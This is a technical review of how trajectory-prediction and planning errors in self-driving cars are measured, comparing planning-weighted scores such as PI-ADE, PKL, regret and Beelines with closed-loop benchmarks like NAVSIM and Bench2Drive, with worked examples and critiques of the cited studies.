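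The causes of these crossings included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction. The robotaxi itself made these crossings, whereas Zoox's crash in April 2025 involved a wrong forecast for another car.

All 62 crossings fail a strict lane rule, but the safety risk that Zoox describes applies only to those in which the vehicle may stop in front of the oncoming lane and another driver may not notice or react. If an oncoming car is travelling at 50 km/h and its driver takes one second to respond and then brakes firmly, the car needs about 30 m to stop. A driver who is 150 m away when the robotaxi stops can easily stop in time, but one who is 25 m away will hit it unless they can steer around it, even if the robotaxi is the same distance over the line in both cases.

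The lack of collisions doesn't show that the crossings were safe either. With no collisions in 62 independent cases, the chance of a collision per crossing could still be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. To narrow this down, investigators would need to know how many of the vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, for how long, and how close any oncoming traffic was. The recall report gives none of these figures.

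## Can an error be weighted by its effect on the car's own plan?

A distance limit or a lane test applies the same rule to every self-driving car, but how much an error matters also depends on how the car uses the forecast. Several research groups therefore weight each error by its effect on the car's own plan. Lou and colleagues did this in a simple way by measuring how far the plan moved, and Cao and colleagues also used such weights.

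*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests the idea in a planning task outside driving, by adding known amounts of error to different parts of a model's predictions. One model had a total error of 0.080, all of it in quantities that didn't affect the plan, and succeeded in 97% of episodes. Another had a lower total error of 0.059, but some of it was in quantities that affected the plan, and it succeeded in 85%.

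### Weights from the planning cost

Many planners give each possible path a *cost*, a number that adds up penalties for leaving the middle of the lane, braking hard, coming close to others and so on. The planner then picks the path with the lowest cost. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, use a cost of the form

c = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

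Each φ is a penalty and each θ sets how much it counts. They chose the θs that best explained how human drivers behaved in 128 nuScenes scenes, so the cost doesn't come from any one company's planner. For each road user, they then calculate g, which is how steeply the cost changes when the predicted position moves slightly. One version of their planning-informed ADE is

PI-ADE = (w₁ · ADE₁ + w₂ · ADE₂ + … + w_N · ADE_N) / N

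wᵢ = 1 + gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to overtake a cyclist, and an oncoming car has already passed and is 40 m behind. Both forecasts are off by 2 m. To keep the sums short, let the cost have a single term for collisions, c = exp(−D²/8), where D is the smallest predicted distance in metres between the ego vehicle and any road user. The cyclist's forecast comes within 2 m, so D is 2 and

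g = (D/4) × exp(−D²/8) = 0.30 per metre

The car behind could move several metres without changing D, so its g is zero. If g were the whole weight, that car's error would be ignored. The formula adds 1 to g, which gives every error at least its ordinary weight, so the cyclist's error has a weight of 2 and the car's has a weight of 1. The PI-ADE is 3 m, compared with an ordinary ADE of 2 m.

In a busy scene, that minimum weight removes much of the benefit. In the earlier example of 50 road users, the forecast for one van is off by 6 m and the others by 0.2 m. If only the van affects the plan, the PI-ADE is 0.44 m. Reducing the other 49 errors to 0.08 m lowers it to 0.32 m, even though the van's forecast is as wrong as before. Ivanovic and Pavone also suggest a weighting based on exponentials of g, but here it gives the road users nearly equal weights. If g is 0.30 for the van and zero for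 the rest, the van's weight is 1.027 and each of the others' is 1.020.

Ivanovic and Pavone's cost for nuScenes also uses the distance to whichever road user comes closest, so its forecast term, taken as written, gives no extra weight to an error about a second cyclist whose predicted path is 10 cm further away than the closest one's. Forecasts also count for little in this cost, with a learned weight of 0.24 for being predicted to come close to someone, compared with 11.9 for being close now. When they used the cost to plan paths, leaving out the forecasts increased the largest deviation from the human driver's path by only about 4 cm on average.

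### Missed intrusions get too little weight

Because g depends on a road user's predicted position, a forecast that wrongly predicts that a van will stay far from the ego vehicle also makes its own error look unimportant.

Ivanovic and Pavone's head-on example uses a third weighting:

w = 1 + max(0, g at the forecast − g at the true path)

The value of g was 0.57 at the true path, 0.90 for the forecast that veered towards the ego vehicle and 0.21 for the one that veered away, so the two forecasts have weights of 1.33 and 1. The paper describes the first score as 25% higher, but these figures make it 33%. The table applies this weighting to the four cases with the two cars in neighbouring lanes, using the collision term from the cyclist example.

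| Case | g at the forecast | g at the true path | Weight | Weighted ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (phantom intrusion) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 2.5 m |
| B (harmless) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.1 m |
| C (harmless) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.1 m |
| D (missed intrusion) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1 | 2.1 m |

Case D ends in a collision but scores the same as the two harmless errors. Ignoring the sign of the difference would fix this. A and D would both get a weight of 1.19, and B and C would get at most 1.04.

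A slope also describes only small changes. The collision term is a smooth bump that is flat at the top, so if a forecast puts a car exactly on top of the ego vehicle, D is zero and so is g. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, object that local slopes can be misleading and that many real planners contain rules for which no slope exists. They instead replace one road user's true path with a predicted one and see how much the car's control command u changes:

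w = the largest value of |u − uₖ| over the K predicted paths

They used these weights to train a model that predicts pedestrians' paths, and tested it in 100 simulated drives. With ordinary training, the car hit a pedestrian in 11 drives and the ADE was 2.09 m. With weights based on slopes, the car had four collisions and an ADE of 1.98 m. With the swapped paths, it had one collision but a slightly worse ADE of 2.14 m. The difference between 11 collisions and one is unlikely to be luck, but the difference between four and one could easily be. When they trained a model only to produce the right control command, the car had 14 collisions, so the weights seem to work best combined with an ordinary accuracy score.

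### Comparing two plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, compare whole plans. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects around the car and once with the objects a detector found. The planner is a neural network that they trained on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. For each quarter of a second up to about four seconds ahead, it gives the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each 30 cm square of a grid. The *planning KL divergence* (PKL) adds up the differences:

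PKL = the sum, over all times and squares, of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability with the true objects and q is the probability with the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified case, the planner chooses at a single moment between carrying on and stopping. On a clear road, it assigns a 90% probability to carrying on. If the detector reports a phantom van in the lane, this falls to 10%, and PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. A phantom van in a nearby car park doesn't change the probabilities, so PKL is zero. If the detector misses a real van in the lane, p and q swap, and PKL is again 1.76. PKL separates errors that change the plan from those that don't, but in this example it gives an unnecessary stop the same score as driving into a van.

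PKL tests detectors, but researchers could adapt it to prediction by comparing the plans a planner makes from true and predicted future paths. Ivanovic and Pavone considered this and rejected it because the result would depend on one particular planner.

Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of flawed detections where PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score disagreed about which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, but the margin is large. The workers' opinions aren't evidence about crashes, however.

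In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) used PKL to rescore every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL ranked the detectors much as the usual accuracy score did (rank correlation 0.93), but the correlation fell to 0.47 among the better detectors. The planner probably explains some of the disagreement. One detector's accuracy fell from 0.53 overall to 0.37 at night, yet its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, perhaps because there was less traffic to plan around.

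### A changed plan and a worse outcome

A large change of plan can be harmless and a small one disastrous. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, illustrate this with traffic cones. One error sends the car on a wide but safe detour, while another moves it only slightly, into a cone. Their score measures how far an error shifts the planner's preference between the best action a* and an alternative a:

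score = [U(a*) − U(a)] with the wrong objects − [U(a*) − U(a)] with the true ones

U is the expected benefit of an action, and the final score is the lowest one that any alternative gives. In scenes where Li and Yang's score and PKL ranked the errors differently, ten human drivers agreed with Li and Yang's ranking 61% of the time.

But this score doesn't always separate phantom intrusions from missed ones either. Suppose a collision loses 100 points, a hard brake loses 5 and carrying on along a clear road loses none. For a phantom van, the score is (−100 + 5) − (0 + 5) = −100. For a missed van, the best action is to brake, and the score is also (−5 − 0) − (−5 + 100) = −100.

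*Regret* does separate the two errors. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* defines it as the benefit of the best action in hindsight minus the benefit of the action the car took. For the phantom van, the car lost 5 points by braking when it could have lost none, so the regret is 5. For the missed van, it lost 100 when it could have lost 5, so the regret is 95.

| Error | PKL | Li and Yang's score | Regret |
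|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom van in the lane | 1.76 | −100 | 5 |
| Missed van in the lane | 1.76 | −100 | 95 |
| Phantom van in a car park | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret can only be calculated afterwards, and it assumes that other road users would have behaved the same way whatever the car did. Still, it seems useful for choosing training data. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* retrained a prediction model on the 20 simulated scenes with the highest regret, and the collision cost in difficult test scenes fell from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it only to 7.2. However, there were only three difficult test scenes.

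### Beelines

*Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving unit, scores safety and comfort separately and doesn't need a planner. It uses a fixed set of simple paths that the ego vehicle might follow, each with a constant acceleration and a starting direction within 15 degrees of the road's, and checks every position along each path.

A position is *exposed* if no real object would have stopped the car before it got there. It is *protected* if the forecast would have made the car stop at or before that position. The two scores are

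safety failure = (exposed, occupied and unprotected positions) / (all exposed positions)

comfort failure = (exposed and free positions that the forecast blocks) / (all exposed and free positions)

Each position counts in proportion to the probability that the ego vehicle would reach it.

For example, a single path might have three equally likely positions. If a real van occupies the second and the forecast misses it, the first two positions are exposed and one of them is occupied and unprotected, so the safety failure is 1/2 and the comfort failure is zero. If the forecast instead predicts a van that isn't there, it blocks the second and third positions although all three are free, so the safety failure is zero and the comfort failure is 2/3.

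To test the safety score, Shridhar and colleagues weakened a prediction system by shortening its forecasts and ran it in simulations of 99 difficult real scenes. Eighteen runs ended in unsafe events, involving 27 pedestrians and cyclists. The endangered person ranked first in their scene in 15 of the 27 cases by the safety score, but in only two by displacement error at three seconds. One person who stepped into the street ranked 9th among all pedestrians and cyclists by the safety score and 120th by displacement error. A cyclist who rode off the road, where the self-driving car was unlikely to go, ranked 108th by the safety score and 3rd by displacement error.

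This is good evidence that the score can find missed intrusions. But shortened forecasts probably cause mostly errors of this kind, and Shridhar and colleagues didn't test the comfort score.

### Measuring What Matters

Da and colleagues, whose *Measuring What Matters* appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, also want a score that reflects how a forecast affects driving. But their formula doesn't include the ego vehicle's plan. It combines displacement error with *diversity*, the spread of the predicted paths, on the theory that a planner in a complicated scene needs to know everything a neighbour might do:

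score = P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE

A neural network estimates P, the probability that the scene is critical, from the recent movements of the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours. In one example, P was 0.12 while traffic moved steadily, and rose to 0.91 when a car that had strayed across the lanes sped up and rejoined the others. In simulated tests, 89% of the scenes that the network labelled critical were critical.

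To measure diversity, Da and colleagues fit overlapping bell curves to the predicted positions at each time step and combine them into one ellipse. They multiply the ellipse's standard deviation along its length, σ₁, by its standard deviation across its width, σ₂, and average the product over all steps. For example, standard deviations of 3 m and 0.5 m give a product of 1.5 square metres.

The diversity can be close to zero even when a forecast covers both things a road user might do. If a van may either wait or pull straight out, the predicted positions all lie on one line, so σ₂ is close to zero. In critical scenes, a less accurate model can also score higher because its predictions are more spread out. With P at 0.9, a model with a diversity of 1.5 and an ADE of 1 m scores 1.25, while a model with a diversity of 3 and an ADE of 4 m scores 2.3. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread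 to places a road user could physically reach, which would help a little.

Da and colleagues tested the score on 9,059 nuScenes scenes in closed loop, with one planner and three prediction models. They measured overall driving performance by scaling safety, comfort and efficiency to the same range and averaging them, as *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) does. The table gives the correlation with this average. They reversed the sign of ADE, so a positive correlation means that lower error goes with better driving.

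| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Da and colleagues found that only the combined score correlated positively with driving performance for all three models, but the correlations were weak. The score accounted for 3% to 7% of the variation in performance. Its correlations with collisions alone were between −0.11 and −0.16, so a better score went with slightly fewer collisions.

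A more serious problem is that the positive result could reflect which scenes are critical more than how good the forecasts are. For MTR and Wayformer, ADE with its sign reversed and diversity both correlate negatively with driving performance, so any fixed mixture of the two would too. The positive result must therefore come from the way P changes between scenes. When an engineer compares two models on the same scene, P is the same for both, so this advantage largely disappears.

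Da and colleagues want to help engineers choose a prediction model, but their correlations compare scenes within each model. They don't report whether the score ranks the three models in the same order as their closed-loop results do, and three models would be too few for a firm conclusion.

### Which planner?

The obvious objection to most of these measures is that their scores depend on the planner. Li and Yang give the example of two cars travelling at 50 km/h. One limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared for comfort and needs about 30 m to stop, while the other can brake at 6 and needs about 20 m. For the gentler car, their score is worst when the detector misses an obstacle 30 m ahead. Missing one at 20 or 25 m is less serious because the car would hit it even if the detector had found it.

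Some of this dependence is right, because a car that brakes gently is in more danger from late information. But missing an obstacle 20 m ahead also matters, because braking at 4 m/s² over that distance would cut the impact speed from 50 to about 22 km/h. A score that treats all collisions alike does not count this reduction.

Using PKL with an unrelated system is harder to defend. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tests several scores as guides to where a car should use extra computing power for perception. PKL scored 0.87 when judged by its own planner's output, 0.36 against the recorded path and 0.24 for a braking system. More encouraging evidence comes from *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which places hypothetical objects around a car to find regions where one would change the car's plan. Using these regions for a simple braking controller with a different planner reduced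 agreement with the reference decisions by only 1.3 percentage points, to 96.5%. The regions that matter may be fairly similar across planners even if the severity of an error differs.

Ivanovic and Pavone learn the cost function from human drivers, and Shridhar and colleagues use fixed paths. Both methods avoid depending on one company's planner, but they rely instead on assumptions about how a car might drive.

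### Road users the planner ignores

If a planner wrongly ignores a road user, an error about that road user gets no weight. In Li and Yang's tests, neither PKL nor their own score penalised a detector for missing a stationary vehicle behind a car that was moving forward. That was sensible in this case, but with a planner that never considers traffic behind the car, there would also be no penalty for missing a motorcycle following closely, like the one that ran into a Zoox robotaxi when the robotaxi braked.

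The weight can't reveal this mistake because it comes from the same faulty planner, but engineers can look for it separately. Philion and colleagues placed a phantom object at each point of a grid around the car and mapped how much the plan changed. If such a map shows no change where an object ought to matter, the planner may have this fault.

Something similar is possible for end-to-end models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes altering a model's internal prediction for another vehicle so that it overlaps the ego vehicle's path, then checking whether the plan changes to avoid it. In the same study, the plan sometimes stayed close to the recorded path even when the internal predictions were wrong. An unchanged plan may therefore be sound, or the model may not be using the prediction. Deliberately creating a conflict helps distinguish these two cases.

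### Cautious planners

A car that creeps past every side street at 20 km/h can stop for a van it failed to predict. Its plan hardly depends on the forecast, so even bad forecasts get little weight. Guo and colleagues' results show a similar effect. The median PKL of one detector was 0.77 overall but 0.13 when the car was stationary. When they surrounded the car with phantom cars 3 m away, PKL was 217 with ten phantoms and only 179 with thirty, possibly because the planner no longer tried to move forward.

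These errors are arguably harmless while the car drives so cautiously, but they could become dangerous if the company later raises the speed and keeps a prediction model whose mistakes never counted. Running the same forecasts through a less cautious planner would expose some of them. Comparing the costs of the plans instead of the plans themselves also helps. In Li and Yang's example, there is a phantom cone on each side of the car's path. The car still drives straight between them, so the plan doesn't change, but its cost rises and their score can detect the error.

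### Comparing different systems

Two planners that always choose the same paths can produce different scores. If engineers multiply every θ in a planning cost by ten, the lowest-cost path stays the same but every g becomes ten times as large. In Ivanovic and Pavone's head-on example, this would raise the weight on the more dangerous forecast from 1.33 to 4.3. Dividing by the total of all the gs removes this problem, but the result shows only which road users matter most within a scene. Li and Yang accept the limitation and advise comparing only scores from the same planner.

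Scores from different scenes can be hard to compare too. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, a collision with a stopped truck had a regret of 11.4 points and an aggressive swerve at a junction had 11.7. Converting the points to probabilities gave 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve, which more sensibly ranks the collision as worse. But the conversion uses exponentials of the points, so it still depends on their scale.

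*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that PKL gives no physical quantity for an individual error, and proposes measuring the effort needed to avoid a collision. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop before the van that blocks the lane 30 m ahead, or at 6.0 m/s² if a wrong forecast delays its response by one second. Engineers at two companies could compare those figures without knowing each other's planning costs, although they would still need to know how long each planner takes to correct the error.

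## Does lower displacement error lead to safer driving?

Lower displacement error does not reliably lead to safer driving. A very inaccurate prediction model usually makes a car drive worse, but among good models, the one with the lowest error often doesn't produce the best driving. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and most studies measure a driving score that mixes safety with speed and comfort.

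### The dynamics gap

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested the link between displacement error and safety directly by running eight prediction models in a simulated car. The models ranged from constant velocity to neural networks that use a map. The simulator, SUMMIT, fills real street layouts with dense traffic that reacts to the car. In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenarios with every pairing of a model and one of two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO plans a short time ahead and picks a speed that avoids the predicted collisions. DESPOT plans for many uncertain futures and accounts for how other road users will respond.

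The researchers measured each model's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded simulator traffic ("static" ADE) and again while the car was driving with that model ("dynamic" ADE). The two differ because a forecast changes the ego vehicle's behaviour, which changes what other road users do. They call this difference the *dynamics gap*. For example, if one model forecasts that a waiting van will pull out, the car slows, and the van's driver sees a space and pulls out. If another model forecasts that the van will wait, the car keeps its speed and the van waits. Both forecasts come true, although a recording could have matched only one of them.

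The paper gives the changes in correlation between measures. If its "total" is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, which fits its description of the results, the correlations with driving performance are:

| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static ADE | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Static minADE (best of six paths) | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Dynamic ADE | −0.77 | −0.51 |

A negative correlation means that lower error goes with better driving. With DESPOT, the models with higher static ADE drove better, but the researchers are sensibly cautious about this result. With only eight models, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for dynamic ADE with RVO is.

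The paper attributes 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT to the dynamics gap. With RVO, switching from ADE to minADE also removes 70% of the same mismatch, so these percentages aren't shares of a whole. Dynamic ADE also comes from the same kind of drives as the performance score, so a model that gets the car into messy situations may do badly on both. Still, a recording can't show what traffic would have done if the car had behaved differently.

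Safety makes up only a third of the performance score. Because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, the score measures safety by the share of time the car spends within 1 m of another road user.

### Slow models drive badly

A forecast also has to arrive in time. The researchers ran DESPOT in real time and again with the simulator slowed down to give the planner 30 times as long to compute.

| Model | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | Driving score, 30 times as long |
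|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest models led to the best driving, and performance generally fell as computing time rose. With more time, the LSTM overtook constant velocity and HiVT almost caught up. ADE doesn't measure this delay, so a model can rank well on a leaderboard even if a real car couldn't run it fast enough. The exact ranking is less useful now, because it depends on 2023 hardware and on a planner that needs many forecasts for each decision.

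### Perfect forecasts, six collisions

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested newer prediction models in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. They chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. They also built smaller "mini" versions of three neural networks and added an oracle that reads the true future from the recording.

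The first planner, MPCC, uses only the most likely path for each road user. The second, RBMPCC, makes a separate plan for each of several possible futures but keeps the plans identical at first, so it can delay choosing between them.

| Prediction model | Parameters (millions) | minADE₆ | MPCC: score | MPCC: collisions in 50 | RBMPCC: score | RBMPCC: collisions in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
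| Oracle | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Simple motion models | – | 2.2 to 3.9 m | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

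MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, but with RBMPCC it scored better than every model except the oracle. It collided once, while the full model collided four times. A difference of three collisions in 50 scenes could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is safer, but the full model's extra parameters, about 56 million, brought no visible benefit here. For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues note that less than 15 cm separates the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard.

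The planner mattered more than the prediction model. Even with perfect forecasts (the oracle), cars using the MPCC planner collided in six scenes. Every model had fewer collisions with the RBMPCC planner, and the total excluding the oracle fell from 49 to 18. One drawback was that cars using RBMPCC drove about 10% slower.

A better combined score also doesn't always mean fewer collisions. With MPCC, the simple motion models tie for the best score outside the oracle but have the most collisions, so the combined score alone isn't enough to judge safety.

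The other road users in these tests follow their recorded paths and don't react, so most of the feedback behind the dynamics gap is missing. Yet lower displacement error still doesn't consistently go with better driving, so something else must contribute. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest it is partly how steady the forecasts are.

### Forecasts that keep changing their minds

A self-driving car makes a new forecast many times a second, but most benchmarks score one forecast per scene. If a model predicts that a neighbouring car will change lanes, then that it won't, then that it will, the self-driving car may brake and accelerate repeatedly, even though each forecast could have a modest ADE.

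Bouzidi and colleagues measure this by comparing two successive forecasts for the same future moment:

inconsistency = (distance between the two predicted positions) / (current speed)

Dividing the shift in a car's predicted position between forecasts by the car's speed gives a measure of inconsistency in seconds. For example, a 5 m shift at 10 m/s gives 0.5 seconds. The AutoBot models averaged 5.5 and 6.1 on this measure, while the other neural networks averaged between 2.6 and 3.2. Driving with the MPCC planner was also worst when it used AutoBot predictions. MPCC depends on a single path and has to replan whenever that path jumps.

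Across the six neural networks in the published tables, more consistent forecasts have a rank correlation of about 0.90 with a better MPCC score, compared with 0.16 for lower minADE. With RBMPCC, the correlations are 0.43 and 0.26. Six models is a very small sample, and the two AutoBots account for much of the 0.90. The 2023 study found only a weak link between consistency and driving, though it tested different models and planners. Consistency is probably worth measuring for a planner that relies on one path, and less important for one that keeps several available.

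### Planning without looking

End-to-end systems output a path for the ego vehicle. For several years, researchers ranked these systems on nuScenes by "L2 error", the distance between that path and the human driver's.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can achieve a low displacement error without sensing its surroundings. They trained a small network with no camera or lidar input. It received 21 numbers covering the car's recent positions, speed, acceleration and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based system. The network can't detect pedestrians, and Zhai and colleagues call it an "impractical toy".

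The command also reveals part of the path the model has to predict, because it depends on whether the human driver moved more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. Without the command, the average error was 0.35 m, still slightly lower than VAD's.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions as well, scored everything with the same code, and added a check for how often a planned path hits the kerb.

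| System | Uses cameras? | Average error | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, motion data and command | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the same speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where a car's current speed is a very good predictor of its position three seconds later. VAD seems to have learned to rely on speed. When Li and colleagues replaced its camera images with blank ones, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they set its speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports the same weakness, with VAD's error rising by more than 800% when the speed input was zero.

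Collision rates on nuScenes aren't strong evidence either. Zhai and colleagues' network had a collision rate of 0.19% against VAD's 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The usual test also divides the road into half-metre squares, which are so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths appear to hit something.

Improving one of these measures can make another worse. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' tests, this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. A planner can also lower its kerb collision rate without driving more safely. Setting VAD's speed input to zero halved its kerb collisions, because a car doesn't hit the kerb if its planned path keeps it still.

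In one experiment, they trained their camera-based planner with and without also training it to recognise the map. On turns, adding the map task raised the average error from 0.81 to 0.89 m but cut the collision rate from 2.25% to 0.78%. On straight roads it made both worse. Because turns make up only about 13% of the test data, the lower collision rate on turns does not show in the overall averages.

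### NAVSIM

*NAVSIM* (2024) replaced distance from the human driver with a short simulation. The system sees one real moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated car follows that plan while everyone else follows the recording. The score is

PDMS = collision score × road score × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision score + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The collision score is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a fixed object. The road score is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and has no other faults scores 0.92. If its time to collision with another vehicle is also too short, it scores 0.50, and if it causes a crash with a road user, it scores 0. A plan that gives a parked van a metre more room than the human driver did loses no points for the difference.

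The developers also removed scenes that were too easy. Driving at constant velocity scored 79% before this filtering and 22% after it, while human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. Camera input did help on the harder scenes, where camera-based systems scored about 84% and a network given only the car's motion and the navigation command scored 65.6%.

The developers checked the score against closed-loop driving by running 151 planners in nuPlan. For each of five types of planner, their score tracked the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with 83 planners. ADE had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score, whereas a NAVSIM-style score had a correlation of 0.83.

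They raised this to 0.89 by adding a second stage. They rendered camera images from places the car might have reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's position, and had the system plan again from each one. Results from places close to where the first plan ended count most. The second stage tests whether a system can recover from its own small mistakes, which a single plan can't show.

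These correlations somewhat overstate the reliability of the new scores. NAVSIM's formula is adapted from nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two should agree to some extent whatever they measure. The 83 planners are also variations on five basic designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 independent systems would. Agreement with a different simulator would be stronger evidence.

### Asking people instead

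*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) uses another replacement for plain distance, the *rater feedback score*. Its dataset contains 4,021 rare driving situations. Experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 for a chosen moment in a scene, and the score depends on how closely a system's plan matches the paths they rated highly.

Xu and colleagues object to NAVSIM's score as well as to ADE. They argue that time to collision is hard to calculate for a flock of birds, and that a car may have good reason to go partly off the road in an emergency, which NAVSIM would score as zero.

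The rater score allows for more than one good answer, which is an improvement. But it is still an open-loop score, and raters can't see what would have happened after five seconds. Differences among the best methods are also tiny. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists published results on the hidden test, where two of the ten best methods score 7.84 and 7.856.

### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

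Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated graphics. Its driving score for a route is

driving score = percentage of the route completed × a penalty for each infraction

The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that gets stuck halfway without hitting anyone.

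Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for systems tested on both benchmarks. They found eight with complete data:

| System | NAVSIM total | Collision component | Progress component | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
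| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

The rank correlation with the driving score is 0.90 for the NAVSIM total, 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for the collision component. For plain L2 error, the reported correlation is −0.36 across a partly different set of seven systems. A negative value means that lower error goes with better driving. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives −0.14. Leaving out one system, TCP, changes the recalculated value to +0.37, so the direction of the relationship depends on a single system.

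SafeDrive has the best collision component of the eight but comes fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The slow-driving penalty therefore doesn't explain SafeDrive's rank, although it may still have run out of time on some routes.

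### What eight systems can support

The 0.90 correlation is unlikely to be a fluke. Two unrelated rankings of eight systems would correlate this strongly only about 0.2% of the time, and removing UniAD, the weakest system, only lowers the correlation to 0.86. But a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be moderate or nearly perfect.

The 0.45 is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. This overlaps heavily with the interval for the total score, so eight systems are too few to show that the collision component is the worse guide. Leaving out just SafeDrive raises the 0.45 to 0.67. The collision component also varies little, with seven of the eight systems scoring between 97.8 and 98.6.

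The data are consistent with nearly all these systems avoiding collisions in NAVSIM's four-second test, which would leave the test unable to separate them. They therefore don't show that avoiding collisions matters little for driving well. The driving score also rewards finishing the route, which favours systems that make progress. A comparison with Bench2Drive's collision counts alone would be better evidence about safety, but Wang and colleagues don't make one.

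The ranks are uncertain because running the same system again in CARLA can change its driving score by about five points, more than the 2.3 points between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. The systems also differ in their cameras, network size and training data, so the comparison can't show that improving a system's NAVSIM score would make it drive better.

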